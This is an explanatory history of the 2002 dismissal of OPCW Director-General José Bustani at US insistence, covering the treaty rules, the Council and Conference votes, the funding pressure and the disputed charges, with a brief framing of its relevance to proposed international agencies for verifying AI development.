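# The removal of OPCW Director-General José Bustani in 2002 and the independence of the heads of treaty agencies

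## What is the OPCW, and what does its treaty say about its head?

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) is an intergovernmental body in The Hague. It verifies compliance with the Chemical Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans chemical weapons and requires states to destroy any they have. A Director-General runs the organisation. In April 2002, at the insistence of the United States, the member states voted to dismiss the first Director-General, the Brazilian diplomat José Bustani, three years before his term was due to end.

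Bustani's case matters for artificial intelligence because proposals for an international agency to verify limits on AI development copy the OPCW's structure. The head of such an agency would supervise the states that fund the agency.

### The Convention and its three organs

The Convention entered into force on 29 April 1997. Its members undertake never to develop, produce, acquire, stockpile, transfer or use chemical weapons. The arms-control researcher Alexander Kelle, in the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research collection *The CWC Review Conference* (2002), described the Convention as the first multilateral agreement to ban a class of weapons of mass destruction, provide for checks that the weapons are gone, and create a new international body to oversee the ban and the checks. The Convention had 147 members in late 2002 and has 193 now.

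Verification begins when members declare any chemical weapons and the plants that made them. They also declare industrial sites that handle chemicals on the treaty's three lists, known as schedules, or that make certain unlisted organic chemicals. Inspectors then visit a selection of sites. At weapons sites they monitor destruction, and at civilian plants they look for signs that anyone is making or diverting chemicals for weapons. By July 2002 they had carried out 1,210 inspections, and members had declared 5,066 sites, according to *Chemical Weapons* (2002), a report by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for the US Congress.

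The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article VIII* sets out the organisation's rules and establishes three organs. One is the Conference of the States Parties, in which every member has one vote. It holds a regular session every year and tries to decide matters of substance by consensus. If consensus fails, the chairman defers the vote for 24 hours and seeks a compromise. After that, the Conference can decide by a two-thirds majority of members "present and voting", which excludes those who abstain.

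The Executive Council is a governing board of 41 member states, which the Conference elects from regional groups for two-year terms. As a rule, 16 of the seats go to the states with the largest chemical industries in their regions. Erik Leklem reported for the Arms Control Association, in *CWC Parties Hold First Conference, OPCW Declared Fully Operational*, that the United States' regional partners had guaranteed it a seat in earlier negotiations. On matters of substance the Council needs two-thirds of all its members, or 28 votes, so an abstention has the same effect as a no. In the Conference, an abstention instead lowers the number of yes votes needed, a difference that mattered in 2002.

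The Technical Secretariat is the OPCW's staff, including its inspectors. In 2002 it had 507 authorised posts, about 60 per cent of them in inspection work. The Director-General is the Secretariat's head and chief administrative officer.

The Conference of member states appoints the Director-General on the Council's recommendation, and the Director-General appoints the staff. The Council supervises the Secretariat's work and answers to the Conference. The Secretariat drafts the budget, and the Council considers it and submits it to the Conference for adoption. Members must then pay shares of the budget, called assessed contributions, according to the United Nations scale, adjusted for the difference in membership. A member that falls two full years behind loses its vote unless the Conference makes an exception. In the OPCW's *Programme and Budget and Working Capital Fund* (2001), the Conference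 approved €61.9 million for 2002 and expected €58.2 million of it, about 94 per cent, to come from assessed contributions. The American share of these contributions was about 22 per cent.

States with chemical weapons or former weapons plants must also reimburse the OPCW for inspecting them, and in the early years they often paid late. In June 2002 they owed more than $2 million for inspections from the previous two years, and the GAO found that the United States owed $1.4 million of it. Late payments and weak budgeting left the Secretariat short of money, and in 2001 it completed 200 of the 293 inspections it had planned.

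### What the head decides

Under paragraph 44 of Article VIII, the Director-General is responsible to the Conference and the Council for appointing the staff and for the "organization and functioning" of the Secretariat. This wording is broad, and the members and the Director-General have disputed its limits.

The head chooses the inspectors and the officials who read their findings. Under the treaty, he must put efficiency, competence and integrity first and recruit from as many regions as he can. Governments still took a close interest in his choices. In May 1997 delegates confirmed Bustani's choices for top management only "after some discussion", as Leklem put it, and Americans held 15 of the senior posts. Maurizio Barbeschi, a former senior policy officer in the OPCW's Verification Division, wrote in the UNIDIR collection that political pressure from member states, which he did not name,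 affected the choice of a later group of about eighty inspectors.

Barbeschi also described an open quarrel over pay grades. Bustani had commissioned an outside review, which recommended higher grades for many posts, and he announced that he would apply it from January 1999. The Council and then the Conference answered that he had no power to do this. Eighty-nine employees took the dispute to the Administrative Tribunal of the International Labour Organization, a court that hears employment cases for many international bodies, and won in July 2000. The members could also intervene in individual appointments. In the 2002 budget, they required two proposed posts to stay empty until the Council approved them.

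The Director-General has limited freedom over inspections. The Secretariat plans visits from the members' declarations, and the Director-General supervises the inspectors, but the members set the number of industrial inspections and divide them among types of plant. Daniel Feakes, a researcher based at the OPCW until 2000, wrote in the same collection that the Secretariat wanted to send 93 of the 132 industrial inspections for 2003 to plants making unlisted organic chemicals. Some of these plants could switch to producing the most dangerous substances on the treaty's lists. The members settled on 60, up from 32 the year before. The OPCW's *Report of the Fifth Session of the Conference of the States Parties* (2000) records that the Conference even confirmed the method for picking sites that handle chemicals on the third schedule. The Director-General also cannot order a challenge inspection,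 which comes at short notice and can reach any location in a member state, because only another member can request one.

The Secretariat's remaining role is to conduct the inspections, and much about them was open to dispute. The treaty provides for a standing agreement at many sites on how inspections will run, but the Council had approved few of these agreements. Without one, inspectors might have to renegotiate their access on each visit.

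Reporting may be the most sensitive part of the job. The final report on an inspection is confidential between the Secretariat and the state concerned, and other members normally see only general summaries. Under paragraph 40, the Secretariat must tell the Council about any doubts over compliance that it has failed to clear up with the state. The head of the Secretariat therefore answers for the decision on whether an explanation is good enough or whether forty other governments should hear about the problem. In March 2002 Bustani informed the Council of unresolved uncertainties from six inspections. The members decide how to respond to such a report, and the Council can ask the state to put things right and can take the matter to the Conference.

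A state under inspection has reason to want influence over the Director-General, because inspectors enter military sites and plants with trade secrets. A government may want lenient inspections at home and strict ones in a rival's factories, and a friendly or nervous Director-General could help with both. The United States had an unusually large stake. It was the biggest contributor to the OPCW's budget and had roughly 30,000 tons of chemical weapons to destroy under inspection. Its chemical industry went uninspected until 2000 because the country was slow to adopt the necessary domestic rules, and several other members demanded to know why their own plants were being inspected in the meantime. It had also repeatedly and publicly accused Iran of running a secret chemical weapons programme, yet it never requested a challenge inspection there. Having such an interest does not prove that a government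 acted on it, and Russia, which also had weapons to destroy and unpaid bills, shared much of it.

### Article VIII on the Director-General

Under paragraph 43, the Conference appoints the Director-General on the Council's recommendation "for a term of four years, renewable for one further term, but not thereafter". If the Council cannot agree and votes, 14 of its 41 members can block a recommendation by withholding their support. A Director-General who wants a second term has to keep the members content during the first, but that incentive ends once the second begins because no further term is possible.

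Under paragraph 46, the Director-General, the inspectors and the rest of the staff may not "seek or receive instructions from any Government" or from anyone else outside the organisation. They are "international officers responsible only to the Conference and the Executive Council". Officials who work for an international organisation and take no orders from any state, including their own, are usually called international civil servants. Bustani remained a Brazilian diplomat by profession, but as Director-General he had no duty to obey Brazil's foreign ministry. The ILO's Administrative Tribunal later ruled on his dismissal in *Judgment No. 2232*, and relied on paragraph 46 to hold that the Director-General is an international civil servant like the rest of the staff.

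The rule is awkward because the Conference and the Council consist of governments. An ambassador who may not give the Director-General an order may still help to pass a Council decision that binds him. Paragraph 46 does not address the case in which one powerful government persuades enough others to join it in doing what it could not do alone.

Paragraph 47 places a matching duty on member states. Each must respect the "exclusively international character" of the responsibilities of the Director-General and the staff, and must not try to influence them in carrying these out. Article VIII sets no penalty for a breach and does not specify who decides whether one has occurred. It is also hard to say where influence begins, since members have the right to criticise the Secretariat in the Council and to vote against its budget.

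Paragraph 49 gives the Director-General, the staff and national delegates the privileges and immunities they need for the "independent exercise of their functions". Such immunities protect officials against arrest and lawsuits in the member states. Separate agreements, including one with the Netherlands as host country, set out the details. The paragraph does not explicitly mention protection against the organisation's own governing bodies.

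Paragraph 19 makes the Conference the principal organ and lets it consider any matter within the scope of the Convention, including the powers and functions of the Secretariat. Under paragraph 20, it also oversees the Secretariat's activities. Paragraph 21 lists its specific tasks, which include appointing the Director-General.

The Convention has no provision for removing the Director-General. Article VIII sets no grounds, procedure or special majority for dismissal, and it does not cover suspension or who takes over if the post falls vacant. The drafters did consider the exclusion of states, since paragraph 2 guarantees that no member can lose its membership. Bustani's contract did not provide for his removal either. In an opinion that he circulated to the members as the OPCW's *Note by the Director-General* (2002), the organisation's Legal Adviser observed that his letter of appointment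 entitled him to end the contract himself, and that the Convention did not provide for ending the appointment during the four-year term. Lawyers have since disagreed about whether the Convention therefore bars dismissal or leaves it to the Conference's general powers.

### José Bustani

Bustani was born in 1945, trained as a lawyer and joined the Brazilian foreign service in 1967. The Conference appointed him on 13 May 1997, two weeks after the Convention entered into force, for a term ending on 12 May 2001 (OPCW, *Appointment of the Director-General*, 1997). The Acronym Institute, a British disarmament research group, reported that the members chose him by consensus and that he said his top priority was persuading Russia to ratify the Convention. Russia had become a member by the time his renewal came up.

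That happened in May 2000, a year before his first term ended. The Council had the appointment added to the agenda of that month's Conference and recommended him on 18 May. The next day, in the OPCW's *Renewal of the Appointment of the Director-General* (2000), the Conference approved him by acclamation, with no recorded objection, for a second and last term from 13 May 2001 to 12 May 2005.

It is unclear how much confidence this showed. Barbeschi wrote that some people saw it as a sign of the members' faith in the OPCW and its leadership, while others suspected that governments had lost interest and let the decision go through out of inertia. The OPCW later told the Tribunal that some members already had reservations about Bustani's management in 2000 and had accepted him because no other candidate was available.

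## How was Bustani removed in 2002?

The United States first tried to remove Bustani through his own government, asking Brazil in January 2002 to recall him as it might recall an ambassador. Bustani described the approach in a letter of 2 April to foreign ministers, which he later circulated to all OPCW members in *Information Relevant to Item 3 of the Provisional Agenda* (2002). By his account, Brazil replied that the request was inappropriate, that it was satisfied with his work and that it had no say over his future.

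*Chemical Weapons Convention Chief Removed at U.S. Initiative* (Brugger, 2002) reports much the same account from an American official, who said that the effort began in late January and that Germany, Japan, Poland and South Korea had joined the United States in contacting Brazil. Bustani later complained that the United States had approached Brazil "unilaterally", so he may not have known that the four other governments took part.

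Pressure on Bustani himself began in February. On the 18th, the deputy head of the American delegation met separately with two officials from Bustani's private office and told each that Bustani had to leave within 30 days if he wanted to avoid damage to his reputation. Otherwise, the American official said, the matter would probably affect the Executive Council's March session. Three days later, Bustani wrote to the US Secretary of State, Colin Powell, and offered to come to Washington at any time. He reminded Powell that the Secretary had called the OPCW's accomplishments "very impressive" a year earlier. He also wrote that, since all the members had elected him, he could not "merely slip away at the request of one or even a few".

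On 28 February the United States asked Bustani directly to resign, and he refused. In early March it sent other governments a paper listing roughly thirty complaints about his management and judgement.

### The Executive Council votes

The Council met from 19 to 22 March. On the eve of the meeting John Bolton, the US under secretary of state in charge of arms control, saw Bustani in The Hague and asked him to resign, American and OPCW officials told the Associated Press in 2005. Bustani would not. According to Bob Rigg, a former aide to Bustani, Bolton then left after a remark along the lines of "Now we'll do it the other way". Rigg was on Bustani's side and was speaking three years later, so the wording may not be exact. Britain also told Bustani before the vote that he should step down, as a minister later confirmed to Parliament (Hansard, 2002).

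During the session the American delegation repeated the request and proposed a motion of no confidence. Brazil objected that the Council had no authority to consider such a motion, but lost a vote on the objection. The no-confidence motion then failed too. Brazil also proposed a committee, open to Bustani, the Council's officers and any interested member, to review his activities and recommend ways to improve dialogue. According to the OPCW's *Report of the Executive Council on the Performance of Its Activities* (2002), all three proposals fell short of the required two-thirds.

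The Council's own report shows that the no-confidence motion failed, although *US Diplomatic Offensive Removes OPCW Director-General* (2002), in the Acronym Institute's journal Disarmament Diplomacy, reported that the Council "carried" it. The vote took place on 22 March. Brazil's objection, which the Council had to deal with first, is dated 21 March, and an Agence France-Presse dispatch of 22 March, published in Dawn as *US fails to oust chief of C-arms agency* (2002), reported that the Council had rejected the motion that day. Bustani's letter of 2 April mentions 19 March, which was when the United States tabled the motion.

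According to figures the British government gave in Hansard, 17 members voted for the motion, 5 voted against and 18 abstained. Disarmament Diplomacy named the five opponents as Brazil, China, Cuba, Iran and Russia, and reported that a 41st member was absent. Bustani told governments that 24 members had voted no or abstained, which is right only if the absent member counts as an abstainer.

The motion needed 28 votes under the OPCW's *Rules of Procedure of the Executive Council* (1997). It received 17, which was also short of a simple majority of 21. Its supporters still outnumbered its opponents by more than three to one, which may explain why some observers thought it had passed. A State Department spokesman argued the same day that the vote showed Bustani could "no longer effectively lead".

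Even 28 votes for the motion would not have removed Bustani, because the Council had no power to dismiss the Director-General. Brugger described the motion as a political marker. The Council's rules bar it from reconsidering a rejected proposal for four months unless two-thirds of all its members agree, so the United States could not easily try again there and its remaining option was the Conference.

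### How the Conference came to meet

The next regular session of the Conference was months away. The OPCW's *Rules of Procedure of the Conference of the States Parties* (2013), a later edition of the rules, provide for a special session if the Conference decides to hold one, if the Council requests one, or if one member requests one and a third of the members agree. A request from the Council would again have needed 28 votes. The United States therefore requested a special session itself on 22 March, the day its motion failed.

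The OPCW had 145 members, so the request for a special session needed the agreement of 48 other states. The rules required Bustani to ask them and, if enough agreed, to convene the meeting that would decide whether to dismiss him. He notified the members on 25 March, according to the OPCW's *Provisional Agenda of the First Special Session* (2002). On 9 April the OPCW (2002) announced that a third of them had agreed. The session had to open within 30 days of the request, and it opened on the last day allowed, Sunday 21 April.

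Governments had no official statement of the reasons for the request when they had to decide whether to support it. The rules require a member to attach an explanatory memorandum to each agenda item it proposes, and Bustani complained in his letter of 2 April that the United States had not done so. The main item on the agenda read only "Decision related to the tenure of the current Director-General".

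In the same letter he warned governments about abstaining. The 18 abstentions in the Council had helped him, but in the Conference, he wrote, "an abstention favours the motion against me", so a government that wanted him to stay would have to vote no. He addressed the letter to the members outside the Council, and all the Council members received it on about 18 April with the papers for the session.

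Bustani's special assistant, Gordon Vachon, evidently missed this point. According to Disarmament Diplomacy, he told reporters a week after the letter that the United States would need two-thirds of the whole membership and might not get it.

### The threat to withhold money

Bustani also wrote on 2 April that the United States was threatening not to pay its contribution unless he left. An OPCW official described "implicit threats" of this kind to Brugger, and the Associated Press later reported that the American delegation had suggested it would withhold its dues. The three accounts agree in substance, but none quotes an American official making the threat, and two come from Bustani and his organisation and may not be independent of each other.

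Bustani told the members on 21 April that the American share of 22 per cent came to €12 million for the year and that the United States had already paid half (OPCW, *Statement by the Director-General at the Special Session*, 2002). The threat therefore concerned about €6 million, roughly a tenth of the OPCW's budget. In March, the Council had recognised that the organisation was already €2.1 million short for 2002 and that the gap would severely affect its work if nobody filled it.

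Bustani asked the members whether €6 million was too high a price for the OPCW's independence. He said the cost might rise to €10 or €12 million if like-minded states also refused to pay. Disarmament Diplomacy quoted a paper written for the delegates by Douglas Scott, president of a Canadian group that campaigned for disarmament treaties. Scott wrote that governments backing the United States might feel they had to do so to save the OPCW from collapse, but that the financial problems could be solved.

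The OPCW's payment notices support Bustani's figures. On 26 April, four days after the vote, the OPCW (2002) reported that states which had paid in full accounted for 39.6 per cent of the year's contributions, and that part-payments by others came to 16.2 per cent. On 15 May it announced, in *The United States Pays Its Assessed Contribution* (2002), that the United States had now paid in full. The share from fully paid states had risen by 21.9 points, about the size of the American contribution, and part-payments had fallen by 11 points, about half that contribution. The United States must therefore have paid half its contribution by 26 April and the other half by 15 May, within about three weeks of Bustani's dismissal.

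The timing fits a threat that the United States dropped once it had what it wanted, but it also fits ordinary late payment. Members were supposed to pay by 1 January, and in mid-May 76 of the 145 had still not paid in full. Brugger reported speculation that some governments voted with the United States to protect the budget, but how many did is unknown.

### The special session

The session opened at 17:20 on 21 April under a Swiss chairman, Heinrich Reimann, with 113 members taking part. In the OPCW's *Draft Decision Under Item Three of the Provisional Agenda* (2002), the United States and 24 other states proposed to end Bustani's appointment "effective immediately". They cited a "lack of confidence" in him, which they said was endangering the organisation, but did not accuse him of specific misconduct. They relied on the Conference's general powers under paragraph 19 of Article VIII. The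 OPCW's Legal Adviser had told the Council on 28 March that the members could not remove a Director-General mid-term.

Donald Mahley, the American ambassador, opened the case for removal by arguing that no international organisation could be managed without its members' support and that Bustani had lost it. The Acronym Institute's *Statements to CWC Special Session, April 21* reproduces his speech. Mahley declined to give much detail about particular failings, and some delegations reportedly booed him for it. He also said that the United States did not seek to create a precedent. Bustani argued that his removal would create one whatever the United States intended, and that any agency head could then lose office because a major contributor disliked his "management style". He said he had refused to resign so that every member would have to take a public position.

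Mahley did give details of one document, which he said the United States had received on 5 April. He said that in it Bustani offered to replace his Australian deputy with an American of Washington's choosing if the session could be avoided. Bustani called this slanderous. In a second *Statement by the Director-General at the Special Session* (2002), the next day, he denied that he or his personal staff had known of any such document. If it was genuine, it would badly damage his claim to be defending the independence of his office. Mahley promised to submit it to the Conference, but the exchange does not establish who wrote it or with what authority.

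The chairman had to defer the vote for 24 hours, during which Brazil's opposition ruled out a consensus. In the same period, the ambassadors of Algeria, France and Sri Lanka calculated that the dismissal would cost the OPCW €217,335.12. All three governments later abstained.

The members voted by roll call on 22 April. The OPCW's *Report of the First Special Session* (2002) records 48 votes in favour, 7 against and 43 abstentions, and lists how each state voted. Belarus, Brazil, China, Cuba, Iran, Mexico and Russia voted against. Disarmament Diplomacy first reported six opponents, leaving out Belarus, and gave the right number in its next issue.

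Support for removal came mostly from Europe and from American allies elsewhere. Every member of the European Union and of NATO voted for it except France, which abstained. Japan, South Korea, Australia and New Zealand also voted for it, as did India, which had chemical weapons to destroy. No Latin American state voted in favour. In Africa, only Botswana and Nigeria did, while 13 others abstained. Every Arab state that took part in the vote abstained.

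According to Hansard, the British government justified its vote by saying that Bustani had clearly lost the confidence of a significant number of Council members and that the OPCW needed a head who could enjoy the confidence of all. This reasoning is partly circular, because the lack of confidence came from the governments that wanted him out. It also lets a determined minority create the grounds for dismissing a Director-General by withdrawing its confidence.

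### What the counting rules did

Both votes required a two-thirds majority, but of different totals. Exchanging the two rules would have reversed both results:

| Vote | Counting rule | Yes votes needed | Yes votes cast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Council, 22 March | Two-thirds of all 41 members (actual rule) | 28 | 17 | Failed |
| Council, 22 March | Two-thirds of the 22 voting yes or no | 15 | 17 | Would have passed |
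| Conference, 22 April | Two-thirds of the 55 voting yes or no (actual rule) | 37 | 48 | Passed |
| Conference, 22 April | Two-thirds of all 145 members | 97 | 48 | Would have failed |

Opinion among the Council's 41 members hardly changed between the Council vote and the Conference vote a month later. In the Council, 17 had voted for removal and 5 against, with 18 abstaining. In the Conference roll call, 18 of these members voted for removal and 6 against, with 16 abstaining and Cameroon missing from the count. American diplomacy between the two meetings therefore produced a net gain of one vote for removal among these states, and Bustani also gained one.

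The abstaining states could have kept Bustani in office. With 48 votes in favour, the motion would have reached the required two-thirds majority against 24 opponents, but not against 25. Seven states voted no, so 18 of the 43 abstainers would have had to join them. The nine Latin American abstainers and nine of the African ones would have been enough.

Many of these governments may have meant to stay neutral, or to avoid offending either Washington or Brazil. Their abstentions still helped the motion, as Bustani had warned. With only seven votes against, 14 in favour would have carried the motion, and its sponsors alone cast 24.

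A rule requiring two-thirds of all member states to vote for removal would have protected Bustani almost completely, because only 98 states answered the roll call and 97 of them would have had to vote against him. The rule would also protect a head who deserved dismissal, since each absence would in effect count as a vote to keep that person.

### Who could vote

Thirty members had no vote on 22 April because they had fallen too far behind with their contributions. The OPCW's *States Parties in Arrears in the Payment of Their Financial Contributions* (2002) lists them and the sum each needed to pay to regain its vote, which was €88 for Nicaragua and €94,285 for Moldova. Twelve of the thirty attended the session, including Moldova, which was a sponsor of the draft decision but could not vote for it.

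The Associated Press reported that 15 states attended without voting rights. That is the difference between the 113 participants and the 98 that voted or abstained. It probably includes three states that were not on the list of debtors: Gabon and Ukraine, which were absent for the vote, and Cameroon, which had taken part in the session but is missing from the roll call without explanation.

Disarmament Diplomacy reported that several states had paid their arrears in the days or hours before the vote. The Secretariat issued a revised list of debtors on 22 April, the day of the vote, which is consistent with late payments but does not show who made them or why. Brazilian newspapers alleged the same day that the United States had agreed to pay some members' dues in return for their support. An unnamed State Department official denied this on 23 April, saying that the United States had not "put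 forward any money to pay anybody's arrears".

The allegation of vote-buying is plausible mainly because nine of the twelve indebted states at the session could have regained their votes for only about €75,000 in total. But the reports do not identify any payment or any state that took American money, and the United States evidently did not pay to restore Moldova's vote, which was certain to be for removal. Bought votes could not have decided the result, since the motion had so few opponents that it would have passed with 34 fewer supporters. Extra yes votes did make the motion harder to block, because every two of them meant that one more no vote was needed. The states that stayed in debt did not decide the result either. If all twelve at the session had paid and voted against removal, there would have been 19 no votes, six fewer than were needed to block the motion.

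### The successor

Bustani lost his post at once, and his Australian deputy, John Gee, took over as acting head. On 24 April the Conference suspended its session and planned to meet again by 10 June to appoint a successor. When the Council met on 31 May, no government had nominated a candidate. The Council set a new deadline of 24 June and appealed especially to developing countries for nominations.

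On 16 July the Council recommended Rogelio Pfirter, a former Argentine undersecretary for foreign policy, whose country had abstained in April. The Conference appointed him by acclamation on 25 July for a full four-year term. The State Department's spokesman said the same day that Pfirter would "do an excellent job" (Rose Gordon, *New OPCW Head Appointed*, 2002).

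## Why did the United States want him out?

The Conference's decision gave only one reason for the dismissal, a "lack of confidence" in Bustani. American officials said he had managed the OPCW badly. Bustani and his supporters said he was removed for his independence, and above all for his efforts to bring Iraq into the Convention in the period before the United States invaded it. Both explanations could be true, and the officials who wanted him out may have had different reasons.

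### The American charges

On 20 March 2002, Disarmament Diplomacy reported, State Department spokesman Richard Boucher cited financial mismanagement, a demoralised staff and "ill-considered initiatives". Brugger reported that in its more specific paper of early March, the United States had accused Bustani of undermining the Executive Council and threatening punitive inspections in five states that had complained to him. It also objected that he had offered his inspectors for work in Iraq against the wishes of member states. The Congressional Research Service (2002), which advises the US Congress, summarised the charges as "disdain" for the Council and inappropriate administrative and budgetary policies.

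A State Department fact sheet of 2 April, cited in *U.S. Initiative to Oust OPCW Director-General* (2002), was subtitled "The Need for a New Organization for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons". The formal explanation that the rules required came last. Bustani circulated it on 19 April, two days before the special session opened, in the OPCW's *Explanatory Memoranda Regarding Items Three and Four of the Provisional Agenda* (2002).

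In *Statement for Special Conference of States Parties*, Mahley (2002) accused Bustani of failing to consult the members, proposing budgets that they could never have accepted and making arbitrary decisions about staff. He said that the Council had struggled to get accurate figures from Bustani during the financial crisis of 2001, though he conceded that the crisis was not entirely Bustani's fault. Mahley argued that Bustani could not have been surprised by the criticism, because the Secretariat's management had been a main topic at almost all of the Council's 28 sessions.

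The *Statement by Ambassador Donald A. Mahley* (2002), made the day after the vote, describes the kind of head the United States wanted. Mahley compared the Conference to a company's shareholders and the Council to its board. He said that a Director-General should show initiative but should not surprise the members or "free-lance" on controversial issues, and that the United States had given Bustani the same advice in 1998.

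Some people outside the American government agreed with part of the American case. Trevor Findlay directed VERTIC, a London research group on treaty verification. In a letter to the Guardian, quoted in Disarmament Diplomacy, he wrote that the OPCW's management and transparency left "a lot to be desired" and that Bustani's struggle to keep his post had done further damage. He also called the American campaign "ham fisted" and blamed unpaid American dues for some of the OPCW's troubles. His account is more useful than most because he had no vote in the matter and criticized both sides.

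Britain had complained to Bustani well before the United States tried to remove him. According to Hansard (2002), the British ambassador and other major contributors called on him on 23 February 2001 to protest against cuts in the inspection programme. British representatives raised further concerns on 5 April, and again on 6 April in a similar joint call. They urged him to be more cooperative, asked for proof that he had tightened financial controls and wanted him to revise his budget for 2002. The British record contradicts Bustani's claim in 2002 that no principal contributor except the United States had told him of any concern about their relationship.

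Britain's explanation of its own vote was weaker. On 23 April a Foreign Office minister, Ben Bradshaw, told members of Parliament of "serious management problems", according to Disarmament Diplomacy's *OPWC Searches For New Director-General after Bustani Dismissal* (2002). He declined to give details because he was not sure that parliamentary privilege protected him from a libel claim. The next day the government instead cited the Council's loss of confidence in Bustani.

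European governments may have supported Bustani's removal without believing any of the charges. Mills (2002), *Summary of Meeting Between Ambassador Don Mahley and U.S. Staff Members*, is an informal account of Mahley's meeting with the OPCW's American employees on 18 March. According to this account, the European Union had concluded that Bustani should resign for the organisation's good because the United States would not give way. The account is second-hand, however, and Mahley had an interest in making European support sound firm.

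### Who caused the financial crisis?

Bustani answered the American paper in a 61-point rebuttal, which the OPCW circulated before the special session. He wrote that auditors had never found financial mismanagement and that the organisation's chief financial and administrative officers had all been Americans nominated by the US government.

The first claim is doubtful. The British government told Parliament that the OPCW had spent £2.5 million more than its income in 2000, and that the external auditor had found breaches of the financial rules. According to Hansard, the auditor also criticised how the Secretariat moved money between parts of the budget and recommended fewer such transfers, although Bustani had written that the auditors had no complaints about them. The British government was defending its vote, but other members could check its account against the auditor's report.

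Transfers mattered because they affected the members' control over spending. The Director-General could move up to 10 per cent of an appropriation himself, provided he reported it to the Council.

Bustani said the deficit arose because the budget counted as income the money that states were due to repay for inspections of their chemical weapons sites. In 2000 one state fell behind in destroying its weapons, so the related inspections did not take place and the repayments never came. This accounts for the missing income, but not for the Secretariat's failure to cut its spending to match. Bustani also said that the Conference had accepted the explanation in May 2001 and had not held him responsible.

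Bustani had a better defence for 2001 and 2002. The CBW Conventions Bulletin, a specialist quarterly, reviewed the OPCW's finances in the issue that opens with Robinson (2002), *What Should Be the Scope of the CWC?*. The OPCW needed €64.1 million to carry out its full programme for 2002 and expected to receive about €58 million. Some €2.1 million of the gap arose because the members had budgeted for staff costs to rise by 3.5 per cent over two years, and they rose by about 9.6 per cent. Most of the rest came from unrealistic income forecasts and late payments. The members had also held the budget flat from 1999 to 2001, and the United States owed most of the unpaid bills for past inspections.

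Late payment did more harm than one would expect from the totals, because the Secretariat could spend only the cash it had and could not carry late money over to the next year. Bustani reported that the OPCW had spent €56 million of the €59.6 million due to it in 2001. When the remaining €3.6 million arrived, he would have to return it to the members as a surplus, although it could have paid for the inspections he had cancelled.

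He also accused the United States of setting the ceiling for the 2002 budget on its own and of blocking an attempt in spring 2001 to guarantee the Secretariat more money. The evidence for both claims is his own word, but the Bulletin's figures support his general complaint. In a paper for the delegates, the Canadian campaigner Douglas Scott traced about a quarter of the American complaints to the inadequate budget. He found no allegation of corruption, disobedience or abuse of power that could be legal grounds for dismissal.

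The record supports the charge of overspending in 2000, and Bustani was wrong to deny that the auditor had found fault. But it does not justify blaming him for most of the shortage that followed, because the members, including the United States, had approved too little money and paid some of it late.

Despite its concern for the OPCW's finances, the United States was reportedly willing to withhold money to force Bustani out. According to Mills, Mahley told the American staff that their government would pay nothing more, not even the second half of its 2002 contribution, unless Bustani resigned. He reportedly said that the United States was ready to "bring the Organization down" because under Bustani the OPCW was not serving its purpose. Mills's account is the most direct report of this threat, and it describes a meeting held a month before the vote.

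### Staff morale and the refused inquiry

Bustani admitted that morale was sometimes low. He blamed the shortage of money, pressure from some members to cut posts, and a rule limiting how long staff could serve, which left them without promotions. He pointed out that turnover among fixed-term staff had been 8 per cent in 2001, compared with the 15 per cent assumed in the budget. Low turnover is weak evidence of contentment, since unhappy employees may stay if they have nowhere better to go.

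In July 2002 the British government told Parliament that morale and planning had improved under new leadership, according to Hansard. But the United States had paid the rest of its contribution soon after the dismissal, so the improvement could have come from the money as easily as from the change of Director-General.

An independent inquiry could have settled much of this. Bustani offered to let any independent body investigate him, if necessary with the help of the UN Secretary-General, and wrote that the United States had told the Council it would not take up the offer. In his speech of 21 April, published by the OPCW, he argued that an inquiry would have shown the charges to be unfounded, but that isn't certain, because it would also have examined the overspending and the transfers. The American refusal still counts against the mismanagement explanation. Mahley said the crisis was too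 acute to wait, but he named no deadline that a short investigation would have missed. The members had to vote on charges that nobody independent had examined.

### John Gee and the offer of 5 April

An American official told Brugger that the "straw that broke the camel's back" was Bustani's attempt to remove his deputy, the Australian John Gee. According to Mills, Mahley was also angry about the treatment of Gee. He said that Bustani had taken responsibilities away from Gee and was trying to scapegoat him for problems with the staff's savings fund. Two of Gee's branches had passed to a Russian official, Batsanov. Mahley thought Bustani did this to make a Russian the only alternative to himself inside the Secretariat, knowing that Washington would never accept one as Director-General.

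Bustani partly confirmed the change in his rebuttal. He wrote that he had moved the health and safety branch and the office for confidentiality and security to the division for special projects. These are probably the two branches Mahley meant. Bustani said the move left him and Gee free to manage the whole Secretariat. He denied sidelining Gee, who still chaired the committees on contracts and investments and had to sign every inspection plan. Gee evidently lost some functions and kept others, but the published documents do not give Gee's view.

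The private offer to avoid the special session, which Mahley had disclosed on 21 April, also concerned Gee's post. According to the passages Mahley read from the 5 April document, Bustani "would be prepared" to replace Gee, whose mandate was about to end, with an American "freely chosen by the United States".

Mahley contrasted this offer with the rebuttal Bustani had sent to foreign ministers the same day, in which Bustani refused to give the biggest contributors special treatment. Mahley also argued that the offer broke the Convention's rule on appointing staff for their competence. If Bustani made the offer, both criticisms are fair.

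Nobody has established who wrote the document. Bustani denied knowing of it and said in a statement published by the OPCW that, if it existed, "it was never prepared in the Secretariat". This leaves open the possibility that someone outside the OPCW, perhaps a friendly government looking for a compromise, wrote it without telling him. The passages contain a mistake in English and refer to Bustani in the third person, which would fit an intermediary. But the third person proves little, because Bustani's own rebuttal also refers to him throughout as "the Director-General".

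The offer cannot explain the American campaign, which had begun more than two months earlier. It is relevant only to whether Bustani was as firm in private as he was in public.

### Iraq

UN weapons inspectors had left Iraq in 1998 after a dispute with its government, and the Security Council could not agree on how to get them back in. The OPCW had already helped the UN deal with toxic chemicals that the inspectors had left in their Baghdad laboratory. Bustani suggested to the Security Council that Iraq could join the Convention and that the OPCW could help end the deadlock. As a member, Iraq would have had to declare any chemical weapons and admit OPCW inspectors. Bustani argued that he was only doing his job, since the OPCW's members had told him to seek universal membership.

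In early 2002 the Bush administration claimed that Iraq still had chemical weapons. Iraq had not had any since the early 1990s, as the Associated Press (AP) noted in its 2005 investigation, so inspectors would have found no arsenal and might have weakened the American case for war. Bob Rigg, Bustani's former aide, told the AP that Washington could not rely on the OPCW for "the findings the U.S. wanted".

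Iraq was one of the grievances American officials stated. In the March 2002 paper, they accused Bustani of seeking an "inappropriate role" there and of intruding on a matter for the Security Council, where the United States has a veto. On 20 March a reporter asked Boucher whether the campaign had anything to do with Iraq or was purely about management. Boucher did not answer directly and said it was about "how the Organisation operates".

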